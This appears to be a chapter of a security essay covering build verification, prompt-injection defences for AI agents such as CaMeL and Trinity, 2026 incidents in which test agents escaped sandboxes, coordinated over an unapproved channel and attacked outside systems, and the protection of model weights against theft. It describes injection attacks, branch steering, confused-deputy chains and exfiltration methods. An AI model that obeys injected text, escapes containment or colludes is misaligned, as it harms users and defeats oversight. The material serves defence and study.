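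The method works only if compiling the same source twice gives identical results. Many programs used to fail this test because their compiled files included the build date or folder name. The *reproducible builds* movement, in which the Linux distribution Debian has been prominent, removes such differences so that independent groups can compile the same source and compare results. If an attacker breaks into one build server and alters its output, the file won't match the others.

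Rebuilding Orion on a clean system and comparing the result with the released version would have exposed the SolarWinds attack. Customers couldn't do this because they didn't have the source code. SolarWinds later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results.

Reproducible builds don't help when the malicious code is in the files that everyone builds from. In 2024, an engineer found a back door that a trusted contributor had put in releases of xz, a widely used compression tool. It was intended to give an attacker access through OpenSSH on some Linux systems. Several groups could have compiled those releases independently and got identical results, all containing the back door.

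Developers can also reduce the amount of precompiled code they start from. In 2023, the Guix project announced that its system for building and managing Linux software could build its compilers from source, starting with a 357-byte program. A person can check a program that short by hand, although the process still runs on an existing Linux kernel and processor.

### Dividing and duplicating hardware

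Some of the ship approach works below the operating system. Google's servers have separate measuring chips for different parts, such as the main processor and the network card. The management controller carries the chips' signed answers to the verifier but can't forge them, so the attestation no longer depends on trusting it. An attacker who controls it can block the answers or switch the machine off, but can't make altered firmware look genuine.

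Using separate processors can also limit the leaks caused by sharing one. The *Guillotine* proposal from Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) would isolate dangerous AI models on dedicated hardware, with physical ways to shut them down, but that hardware, the supervising software and the physical safeguards make up its own trusted base.

Checking across vendors is harder for chips than for compilers, because nobody can rebuild a processor from its source for comparison. Engineers can give the same task to different processors and compare the answers. Each main flight computer in the Boeing 777 contains three different makes of processor, so that a design fault in one make cannot control the aircraft alone. Like voting between kernels, this method suits small, important decisions but does not keep data secret.

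Open designs help with part of the problem. Google uses the open-source projects OpenTitan and Caliptra in its security chips, so outsiders can look for mistakes in the designs, but they can't easily confirm that a factory followed them. Inspecting a finished chip in enough detail usually destroys it, so a buyer can examine samples but not the chips it installs.

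## AI agents: designing for a model that will be misled

Unlike firmware and operating systems, which follow instructions that somebody wrote in advance, an AI agent chooses its own steps, partly on the basis of text that strangers may have written. Suppose the clerk's firm gives her an assistant, a language model that can read her mailbox and files and send email in her name. She asks it to summarise the morning's mail. One message looks like a supplier's newsletter but includes a line telling any AI assistant to forward the latest salary file to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the attacker gets the file without exploiting a software flaw or stealing a password. This is *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone places instructions in material that a model reads and the model follows them.

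### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes its input as a sequence of *tokens*, or short pieces of text. The firm's standing rules, the clerk's request and the newsletter all go into the same sequence, and the model does the same kind of calculation on all of them. Developers add markers to show where the user's words end and a document begins. But Bhattarai and Vu (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that the markers are tokens too, so an attacker can imitate them.

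Databases once had the same weakness. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form, and a badly written program pastes it into its own command. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's words to the database separately, so that the database never runs those words as a command. Simon Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he named prompt injection after this attack, and that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey one kind of text while only processing another.

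Bhattarai and Vu turn the point into a theorem. If trusted and untrusted text reach a model in one stream and can be told apart only by their content, the model will have a nonzero probability of treating some hostile text as an instruction. Their proof is a sketch, and the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a language model gives almost any output some tiny probability. The theorem doesn't establish whether an attack works one time in ten or one time in a billion. But it does imply that training alone can't guarantee that attacks will fail, and that a second model set to guard the first has the same problem if it reads the same text.

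### Filters and training

Most measurements of how often prompt injection works use *AgentDojo*, a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email and making bank payments, with 629 security tests. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted it for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models, with no protection beyond the models' own training:

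| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 28% | 2.1% |

The newer models do far better than GPT-4.1. Flash Lite's low figure is less reassuring, because a model that fails most of its user's tasks will probably fail many of the attacker's too. In a separate count, Fable 5 refused about half of the ordinary tasks, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark as a security test.

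At a success rate of 1.5 per cent, an attacker who sends 100 hostile messages has about a 78 per cent chance that at least one works, if each attempt is independent. No attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded, but that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.4 per cent, which would give the same attacker about a 33 per cent chance. The benchmark also used fixed attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the zero as immunity, and cite large-scale tests in which people adapted their attacks and got through every leading model they tried.

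The clerk's firm could add a filter, often another model that looks for hostile instructions and removes them. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, compared a dozen defences. On AgentDojo, one such filter, PromptArmor, cut the success rate of attacks on the model Qwen3-max from 21.2 to 0.8 per cent. On AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers refine their text in advance and spread it over several records that the agent reads during a long task, it cut the rate only from 76.3 to 60.3 per cent. Training has similar limits. SecAlign, a training method, cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.3 from 15.5 to 1.5 per cent on AgentDojo, but only from 82.1 to 45.6 per cent on AgentLAB. The share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the model completed also fell, from 60 to 48 per cent.

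Consider a clerk who asks an AI assistant to summarise a newsletter containing a line that tells the assistant to send out the salary file. If a filter catches the line, the clerk gets her summary and never learns of the attack, but if the filter misses it, the assistant may send the file. Adding more filters may not help much, because the attacker can rent the same assistant and reword the line until it gets through.

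### Least privilege for the assistant

The firm can also limit what the assistant can do. To summarise new mail, the assistant only needs to read the inbox. If the firm gives it only that access for this task, the attacker can't get the salary file out, even if the model obeys the hostile line. The attacker can still spoil the summary, for instance by getting the model to include an instruction for the clerk to phone a fraudulent number.

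An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent reads untrusted text, has access to private data, and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. An agent that reads untrusted text and can delete mail could still be made to delete all her mail, so the trifecta is a test only for data theft.

The clerk's next request, to send a colleague, Priya, the salary file she asked for, needs all three. A general permission to send email would allow messages to the attacker as well as to Priya. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) makes the same point about sandboxes, which can stop a program from opening a forbidden connection but can't stop it from misusing email if email is allowed. For this request, the firm needs a narrower rule that allows only one message, to Priya, with that file.

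Nobody will write such a rule by hand for every request. In ToolFence, a model that is given only the user's request and the list of tools writes the rules before the agent reads any mail. Ordinary code then checks each action, including details such as the recipient or amount. When Li and colleagues switched off the checks on these details in one test, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent, because attackers could keep the permitted tool and change who received the money or the message. The first set of rules often omits a necessary step, so another model reviews requests for extra permissions. Security then depends on that reviewer too, and Li and colleagues found that a series of misleading records could lead it to grant too many permissions.

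### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

For some requests, nobody can name the right recipient in advance. Suppose the clerk says, "Send the salary file to the auditor. His new address is in his last email." The assistant has to take the address from a message that an attacker might have forged.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models. One plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. This stops a malicious email from adding steps to the plan, but the email can still supply a wrong address that the plan then uses.

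CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds a record of where each piece of data came from. The auditor request would go through these steps:

1. The *privileged model* reads the clerk's request and a description of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: get the auditor's last email, find his address in it, fetch the salary file, and send the file to that address.
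2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. To find the address, the interpreter calls the *quarantined model*, which reads the email and has to return something in the form of an email address. This model can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording its source and who may read it. Anything the program derives from that value gets the tags as well, so the address carries a tag showing that it came from an email.
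5. Before every use of a tool, the interpreter compares the tags with the firm's policy. The policy might always allow reading mail, but allow sending a file only to an address that the firm already trusts. For any other address, the clerk has to approve.

CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Its capabilities are the tags, which describe data, whereas capabilities in operating systems grant access.

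With CaMeL, the newsletter can only affect the wording of the summary in the clerk's first request, because the program for that request has no step that sends mail. In the auditor's case, a forged email could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The interpreter would find that the address came from an email and isn't on the trusted list, and would ask the clerk to approve sending to it, so the theft would depend on her answer. If she has approved twenty such actions that morning, she may approve this one without reading the question. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

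### What CaMeL costs in unfinished work

The first version of the CaMeL paper reported that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues later raised this to 77 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the same agent without protection. Others have reported much lower figures. In Li and colleagues' test with Qwen3-max, CaMeL completed 43 per cent of tasks, compared with 66 per cent for the unprotected agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version completed 29 of 97 tasks. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded in either test.

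Policies account for part of the difference. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack and completed 37.5 per cent of the tasks. Turning the checks off roughly doubled the number of tasks completed but let some attacks through. A firm that quotes the higher task figure and the lower attack figure may be combining results from two different configurations.

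An agent that does nothing also cannot be hijacked. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 failed attacks on CaMeL in which the user's own task also went unfinished. In 84 per cent of them, the agent stopped after at most two tool calls. The model in that test, MiniMax-M2.7, often failed to write a program that the interpreter could run, so the results reflect the model as much as the design.

CaMeL seems to reduce performance less for stronger models. On a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. They ran CaMeL without policies, so a firm that needs policies should expect a larger drop.

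CaMeL is also slower and uses more computing power. Li and colleagues measured an average of 82 seconds per task, compared with 6 without protection. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed nearly three times as many tokens. People may accept a wait of over a minute for a bank transfer, but few would accept it for every email.

### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL's interpreter is part of its trusted base, and Garby and colleagues found flaws in it. First, a value can reveal a secret by staying the same. Suppose a program starts with the public note "low balance" and changes it to "high balance" if the account holds more than 10,000 dollars. CaMeL tags the note as secret only if the change happens. Otherwise the note stays public, and anyone who reads it learns that the balance is low. Another flaw comes from the ordinary code around the interpreter, which restarts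 a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one small fact about a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal all of it.

Garby and colleagues built their own agent on a small programming language and used a proof checker to prove that the language's interpreter tracks such flows correctly. The proof covers the program that actually calls the model, just as seL4's proof covers the kernel that runs. It has a similar limit, because people must still label data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

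Connecting several protected agents creates another gap. Suppose one agent searches a database, a second sends notifications, and a third coordinates them, each protected by CaMeL. A hostile line in the database reaches the coordinator as properly tagged data. The coordinator then pastes it into a request to the notification agent, which treats everything in a request as an instruction from its user. The notification agent becomes a confused deputy, although each agent has followed its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack that sent applicants' details to an outsider. On their benchmark, such attacks succeeded in 0.5 per cent of cases against GPT-4.1 and 0.4 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They fixed the problem by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter refuse to put data in the instruction channel. After this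 change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded.

### Trinity: a reference monitor for agents

Bhattarai and Vu, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, start from Anderson's reference monitor, which checks every access. Their three-part design, the Trinity Defense Architecture, treats the model as an untrusted program that may only make suggestions.

The first is a *command gate*. The firm draws up a finite list of actions, such as reading a document or sending an email, and the model has to propose one of them in a fixed format. Ordinary code allows or refuses the proposal based on the user, the task and the data involved. If the proposal is allowed, a trusted adapter turns it into a real command. The code doesn't interpret the newsletter's prose, however persuasive it is.

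The second part labels data as untrusted, internal or confidential, and blocks confidential data from going to a less protected place unless someone explicitly releases it. The labels also apply to the assistant's memory, because an assistant that learned from one researcher's experiments could otherwise mention unpublished work to another.

The third part separates a *planner* from a *worker*. The planner reads outside material but can't use privileged tools. The worker carries out approved actions and receives only labelled extracts.

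In this design the planner reads the newsletter, which CaMeL's privileged model never does, so the hostile line can change what Trinity's model proposes. Only the policy prevents harm. The clerk's assistant might propose opening the salary file and emailing it outside, but the gate would refuse to send it because the file is confidential and nobody has released it. Bhattarai and Vu also suggest, as an example, a rule against opening confidential material when the latest input is untrusted, unless the user confirms. That rule would stop applying if the clerk typed "carry on", because the latest input would then be trusted even though the newsletter was still affecting the model.

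| | CaMeL | Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| The planning model | Trusted to turn the request into the right program; sees no outside text | Untrusted; reads outside text |
| Code that has to be correct | The interpreter, its tags and the tools | The parser for proposals, the policy engine, the labelling and flow checks, the tool adapters and the audit log |
| What people have to get right | The request, the policies and any approvals | The list of actions, the policies, the labels and any approvals |

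Both also depend on the operating system and hardware underneath.

Bhattarai and Vu prove that if the gate works correctly and nothing can go around it, the model can't cause a forbidden action. This follows almost directly from the definition of a correct gate. The hard part is building one and writing its policies, and they call the difficulty of designing a gate the objection they take most seriously. They propose targets, including no forbidden actions in tests and a loss of less than 10 per cent in task success, but report no results. In Li and colleagues' test, CaMeL lost about a third of the tasks that the unprotected agent completed, so the 10 per cent target looks ambitious.

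### Permitted actions that do harm

A gate that checks one action at a time can approve every step of a harmful plan. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) lists this among the risks of agents, which may combine harmless operations into an unsafe sequence. If the clerk's assistant may pay any invoice under 500 dollars without asking, an attacker could take 19,600 dollars by sending 40 false invoices for 490 dollars each, all within the limit.

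The firm can limit totals as well as single payments. In a test on banking tasks, Li and colleagues measured the share of unauthorised proposals that increasingly detailed rules let through. Rules that checked only the tool let through 89 per cent. Rules that also checked where values came from, and whether the action belonged at that stage of the task, let through 45 per cent. Adding a limit on how often the agent could use each permission reduced this to 6 per cent. Many of the test cases were reused permissions that Li and colleagues had added, so the size of the last drop partly reflects how they built the test. Such a limit also works only for things that somebody thought to count. For example, the assistant might answer harmless questions from ten outsiders about the director's diary, and the answers together could reveal a planned merger.

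Code that checks where instructions come from can't detect that an attacker has deceived the user. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent, and both involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file. Source tracking correctly showed that the instruction came from the file, as the user intended, so blocking it would have meant refusing all payments of this kind. Li and colleagues had a similar case, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord.

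Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to confine because their actions have little fixed meaning. A rule can distinguish sending an email from reading one, but a click at a certain point might accept cookies or delete an account. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the planning model writes out every branch of its plan before it sees the screen. These plans averaged about 40 branches, against fewer than 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and the agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Although an attacker couldn't add a step to the plan, Foerster and colleagues identify an attack they call *branch steering*, in which a fake cookie notice drawn inside an advertisement leads the agent to click on the advertisement by following its own plan for dismissing cookie notices.

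An agent can do harm without an attacker. If the clerk asks her assistant to clear out old mail, it may delete the only copy of a contract that it wrongly classes as unimportant. Neither CaMeL nor Trinity would block this, because the assistant has permission to delete, the request is genuine and the data came from her own mailbox. Bhattarai and Vu accept this limit and claim only to prevent unauthorised actions. The firm can reduce the damage by making actions reversible, for example by moving deleted mail to a folder for 30 days. That doesn't help with a payment or a message that has already gone out, so approval requests are best kept for those actions, since the clerk has limited patience for them.

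### Sandboxes and the incidents of 2026

Agents that write and run their own software also need a sandbox, usually a virtual machine with few files and little or no network access. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) includes such machines in a layered defence for agents, along with monitoring of their requests to the operating system. A sandbox works without interpreting what the agent is trying to do, so it is a useful backstop for policies that depend on that interpretation. But in 2026, agents being tested at two leading AI companies escaped the environments meant to contain them.

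On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills, and OpenAI had relied on isolation to keep them apart. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel nobody had approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

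OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a restriction on its network access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

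Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported that code from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic had wrongly set up the configuration that should have kept the models away from real targets. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted external tests of hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

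METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly to be an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked. If so, no outsider misled the agents, and keeping hostile text away from them would not have prevented the attack. CaMeL relies on its planning model to write a program that does what the user asked, so its design assumption fails if the model pursues something else. Trinity doesn't make this assumption, but its gate covers only the tools that go through it, and an agent that can run its own code may find a way around them. The sandbox then has to contain the agent, and each agent's isolation from other agents needs to be tested separately from its isolation from the internet. OpenAI also needed faster detection, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

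## Model weights and AI data centres: protecting a secret that cannot be recovered

After NotPetya, Maersk reinstalled its servers in ten days. Much of the case for building systems like ships depends on such recoveries, because limiting damage is most useful when the owner can then repair it. A firm can restart a stopped service and restore altered data from a backup, but it cannot take back a secret that someone has copied.

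A firm that loses a password can change it, which makes the stolen one useless. It cannot do the same with the *weights* of an AI model, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, because the thief would still have the old model even if the firm trained a new one. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

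A thief can also remove a model's safeguards. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) says his research group stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

Dividing a system among several sites can make the theft of a secret more likely. Suppose a company runs its model in ten data centres, and attackers have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of breaking into each (invented figures). If they only shut down the centres they enter, the company will almost never lose more than a tenth of its service. If they copy the weights, one break-in is enough, and the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single data centre. The company therefore has to weigh the more reliable service it gets from extra copies against the greater risk of theft.

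A company can't easily protect model weights by splitting them among several holders, as it could with a signing key, because the model needs all the weights to run. For the same reason, an attacker who steals half the weights gets far less than half their value, unlike a thief who takes half the money in a safe.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

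| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, a second login factor |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, enclaves, four independent layers |
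| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

Independence matters here because in the earlier example, where a tenth of each layer's misses had a shared cause, going from four layers to eight would have achieved almost nothing. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

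RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements for achieving it. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to 1 billion dollars.

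The draft's design puts research and training on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay on smaller isolated networks within it, each of which occupies a single building and runs only tested and signed software. The draft calls these "Weight Enclaves", but they are whole networks, not regions inside a processor. Links between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Staff work in pairs in the most sensitive areas, and the buildings need shielding to keep radio signals from leaking out.

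A network like this can't serve the public. The draft is mainly for a laboratory that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. A company that sells access to the same model would have to keep another copy somewhere less isolated.

The laboratories' own security levels are harder to establish. In February 2024 Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Anthropic described new measures to protect weights against attackers other than states, which corresponds roughly to SL3. The task force's draft is a better guide to 2026, because senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. It treats SL5 as years away and lists hardware that nobody sells yet. But it is neither a laboratory's rating of its own defences nor an outside audit.

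### Limits on outgoing data

An attacker who breaks into a server that holds the weights still has to get them out. At one megabyte a second, sending out one terabyte takes about 11.6 days. A limit on outgoing data therefore makes the theft gradual and gives defenders time to notice it. The limit applies whatever flaw the attacker used to get in. The device that enforces it only counts bits, so nobody has to recognise the stolen data.

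That device has to be separate from the servers, since an attacker who controls a server could switch off a limit in its software. The agent that got past OpenAI's network restriction in September 2026 is another reason to enforce such limits in hardware.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its weights. It argued that the large size of the weights helps the defender, and expected the limits eventually to become low enough that a thief would struggle to copy the weights out before being caught. To judge such a limit, an outsider would need to know the permitted rate, the size of the smallest copy worth stealing and how quickly the company would detect the theft.

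The smallest copy worth stealing may be much smaller than the original. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that a thief can compress weights far more than a company would for everyday use, because he can afford to retrain the model afterwards to repair the damage. They claim compression of 16 to 100 times. At one megabyte a second, that would make a large difference:

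| What the attacker copies | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A model with 1.8 trillion weights, at 16 bits each | 3.6 terabytes | 42 days |
| The same model, compressed 16 times | 225 gigabytes | 2.6 days |
| The same model, compressed 100 times | 36 gigabytes | 10 hours |
| A model with 70 billion weights, uncompressed | 140 gigabytes | 1.6 days |

The evidence for the higher figures is thin. Brown and colleagues ran full tests only on small models. One with 1.5 billion weights scored 56.5 per cent on a multiple-choice exam before compression and 54.9 per cent after about fourteenfold compression. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at roughly tenfold compression, though it got far less retraining. For a model with 70 billion weights, they measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals but did not test the model's performance. A defender should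 probably still plan for tenfold compression or more, since thieves can improve their methods after the company has set its limit.

### What customers' traffic does to the limit

A company that sells access to its model has to let the answers out, and a thief can hide stolen data among them. Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take with the formula

time = compressed size / (data per user per day × number of accounts × hidden share)

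They allow the attacker up to 200,000 fake accounts and assume that he can use a tenth of what each receives. For the model with 1.8 trillion weights, their figures give:

| What each user receives in a day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
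| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Customers' traffic therefore matters even more than compression. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some called them extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. Both views are reasonable, because the limits suit a service that sends only text but not one that sends video. A company that offers both can keep its language model on servers that send out only text, and generate voice and video on other machines.

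A slow theft fails only if someone notices it. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day. At that rate, a thief who needs 188 days succeeds about 83 per cent of the time. If the company raised the daily chance of detection to 1 per cent, the thief would succeed about 15 per cent of the time.

Compression can help the defender too. Brown and colleagues assume about 100 million daily users, whose text would add up to 3 terabytes a day, or about 35 megabytes a second. If the limit were set that high, an attacker who took over the entire channel could copy the whole model in little more than a day. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) found in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that asking a model to rewrite its answer briefly, then encoding the result with the help of a second model, cut the answer to about 3 per cent of its original size. This works because a language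 model can predict most of the next words in ordinary text, so the encoding has to record only what the model fails to predict. The same traffic would then fit through a limit of about one megabyte a second, and copying the model would take about 40 days even if the attacker used the entire channel.

Another experiment cut the output to ten bits per problem. A small model outside the boundary attempts the problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own work, which the large model inside answers. On problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve, this corrected between 7 and 72 per cent of the answers, depending on the test. But much of the gain came from the small model's extra reasoning. On one set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 23 per cent with the large model's help and 19 per cent when it answered its own questions. On a set of competition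 problems, it did better answering its own questions. The rewriting method looks more practical for now.

If someone steals the weights, a hidden mark in them can show which site the copy came from and when. Brown and colleagues found that such a mark survived ordinary retraining, but did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A mark may help the company find the leak or take someone to court, but it doesn't get the weights back.

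None of this protects small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation. A ten-kilobyte description of a training method would take a hundredth of a second to cross a boundary limited to one megabyte a second. Someone who learned enough of these methods and had enough computing power could build a comparable model without stealing any weights.

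### Enclaves on AI accelerators

Limits on outgoing data do little against someone who can walk up to the machine. Laboratories often rent computers from cloud companies, whose staff control both the building and the software beneath the model. The chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, called *accelerators*, increasingly offer enclaves for this situation. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues want, the weights would travel like this:

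1. They reach the server encrypted, so the server's main processor and operating system can't read them.
2. The accelerator blocks the rest of the server from its memory, then decrypts the weights.
3. It does its calculations. Anything it sends to another accelerator travels encrypted.
4. It encrypts the results before it lets the server have access to its memory again.

The operator could still switch the model off and see when it was working and how much data went in and out, but would not see the weights or the customers' questions. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that enclaves were the right next step for protecting weights, although they considered the technology immature in 2024.

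Accelerators on sale in early 2026 fell short of this design. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on an enclave in the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code. An attacker who breaks that enclave, perhaps by attaching a device to the processor's memory wires, may also be able to defeat the accelerator's protection. The makers' threat models exclude physical attacks, as they do for enclaves on ordinary processors.

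An enclave can also run permitted operations in a harmful order. If one operation copies a block of memory and another sends a block to the network, an attacker who controls the schedule could run one after the other to send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues mention two remedies. A research design from 2024, Ascend-CC, has the accelerator verify the sequence of tasks and leaves the main processor out of the trusted base. A laboratory could instead combine operations into larger fixed programs and check that no combination of these can leak data. This wouldn't require a new chip, but the laboratory would have to repeat the check whenever its engineers changed the programs.

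Attestation gives enclaves another use. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) calls the existing tools a patchwork and proposes extending them to whole data centres, adding tamper-evident cameras and verifiable controls on who enters. A laboratory could then prove to a regulator which safeguards it was running without revealing its weights. The regulator would have to trust the chipmaker, which might be acceptable within one country, but two rival governments are unlikely to agree on a chipmaker that both trust.

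### Checking computers that neither side trusts

Suppose that the United States and China agreed to run only approved AI models. Each would want to check the other's data centres, and each would suspect the other of using the checks to steal weights. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way to do this without a chip that both trust. The fast hardware stays untrusted, and a few small devices do the security-critical work:

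1. Simple devices on the network cables, with no software to attack, compute hashes of all the traffic in and out of a group of AI servers. Only the hashes leave the building.
2. The owner stores the traffic itself.
3. Later, the inspecting country picks some hashes at random. The owner puts the matching data into a sealed room on its own site and can't substitute other data, because the hashes wouldn't match.
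4. In that room, fast accelerators repeat the original calculation. A small trusted device gives them the inputs but not the answer that the owner claimed, then compares the two answers itself. A dishonest accelerator therefore can't just copy the expected result.
5. At least three sets of equipment, trusted respectively by the owner, the inspector and a third party, must agree before a verdict leaves the room. Both countries see exactly what leaves.

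The only parts that both countries have to trust, such as glass splitters that send the same light down two fibres, have no computing logic and are simple enough to inspect under a microscope. Each country also needs small digital devices of its own that it trusts, but it doesn't have to trust the other's.

Random checks can be effective even if they cover little of the work. If one calculation in 10,000 breaks the rules, checking 50,000 at random has about a 99.3 per cent chance of catching at least one violation (1 − 0.9999^50,000). A government that wants to hide its cheating has to escape every check, and inspectors can recheck old records with better software.

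Sampling works when discovering a broken rule a month later is still useful. It can't protect the weights in the sealed room, because leaked weights can't be recovered, and part of the equipment there comes from a rival that would like to have them. Cankaya points out that even a few leaked bits could matter there, and that a dishonest device could leak a bit by failing on purpose. The proposal therefore limits how many faults the two sides will tolerate before they investigate. The room might hold only three racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a data centre.

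Nobody has built the whole system. Engineers would have to account for every message that leaves the servers, including routine maintenance traffic, and distinguish equipment failures from treaty violations. The three sets of equipment also must not share flaws, which Knight and Leveson's experiment with student programmers showed is hard to arrange. The proposal also relies on guards and inspections, so its trusted base includes people.

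The design could also be useful within a single company. The software that runs a modern accelerator is large and changes constantly, so it is poorly suited to the trusted base. A device that counts outgoing bits or computes hashes is small enough to examine completely, and engineers can keep it unchanged when they replace the accelerators behind it.

### How much new infrastructure will AI developers need?

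A small trusted base is easiest to maintain if it rarely changes. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* asks whether an AI company could keep its trusted base stable once AI agents do most of its research. The paper's scenario has 200,000 copies of an expert programmer, each thinking at 30 times human speed, and some of them may be secretly working against the company.

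In the better case, the agents use the company's computers much as its human researchers do. They submit jobs to a scheduler, which limits what each job can reach, and other people maintain the scheduler. In the worse case, the agents also rewrite the scheduler, the operating system and the network software, so they are writing the trusted base that is supposed to contain them.

Redwood Research describes several pressures towards the worse case. Companies now waste some computing power to save researchers' time, for example by giving each researcher a separate environment. By Redwood's rough estimate, the scenario leaves each worker about a thousandth of the present computing power, so this waste would become harder to accept and agents might end up sharing machines. New kinds of network hardware need new code, and agents may be able to make existing code run much faster. The company may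 also want to replace outside software because it fears that its enemies know the flaws.

There is also pressure towards stricter permissions, because agents don't lose patience with them as people do. Redwood Research reaches no firm conclusion, and says the infrastructure engineers it consulted mostly hadn't thought through this future.

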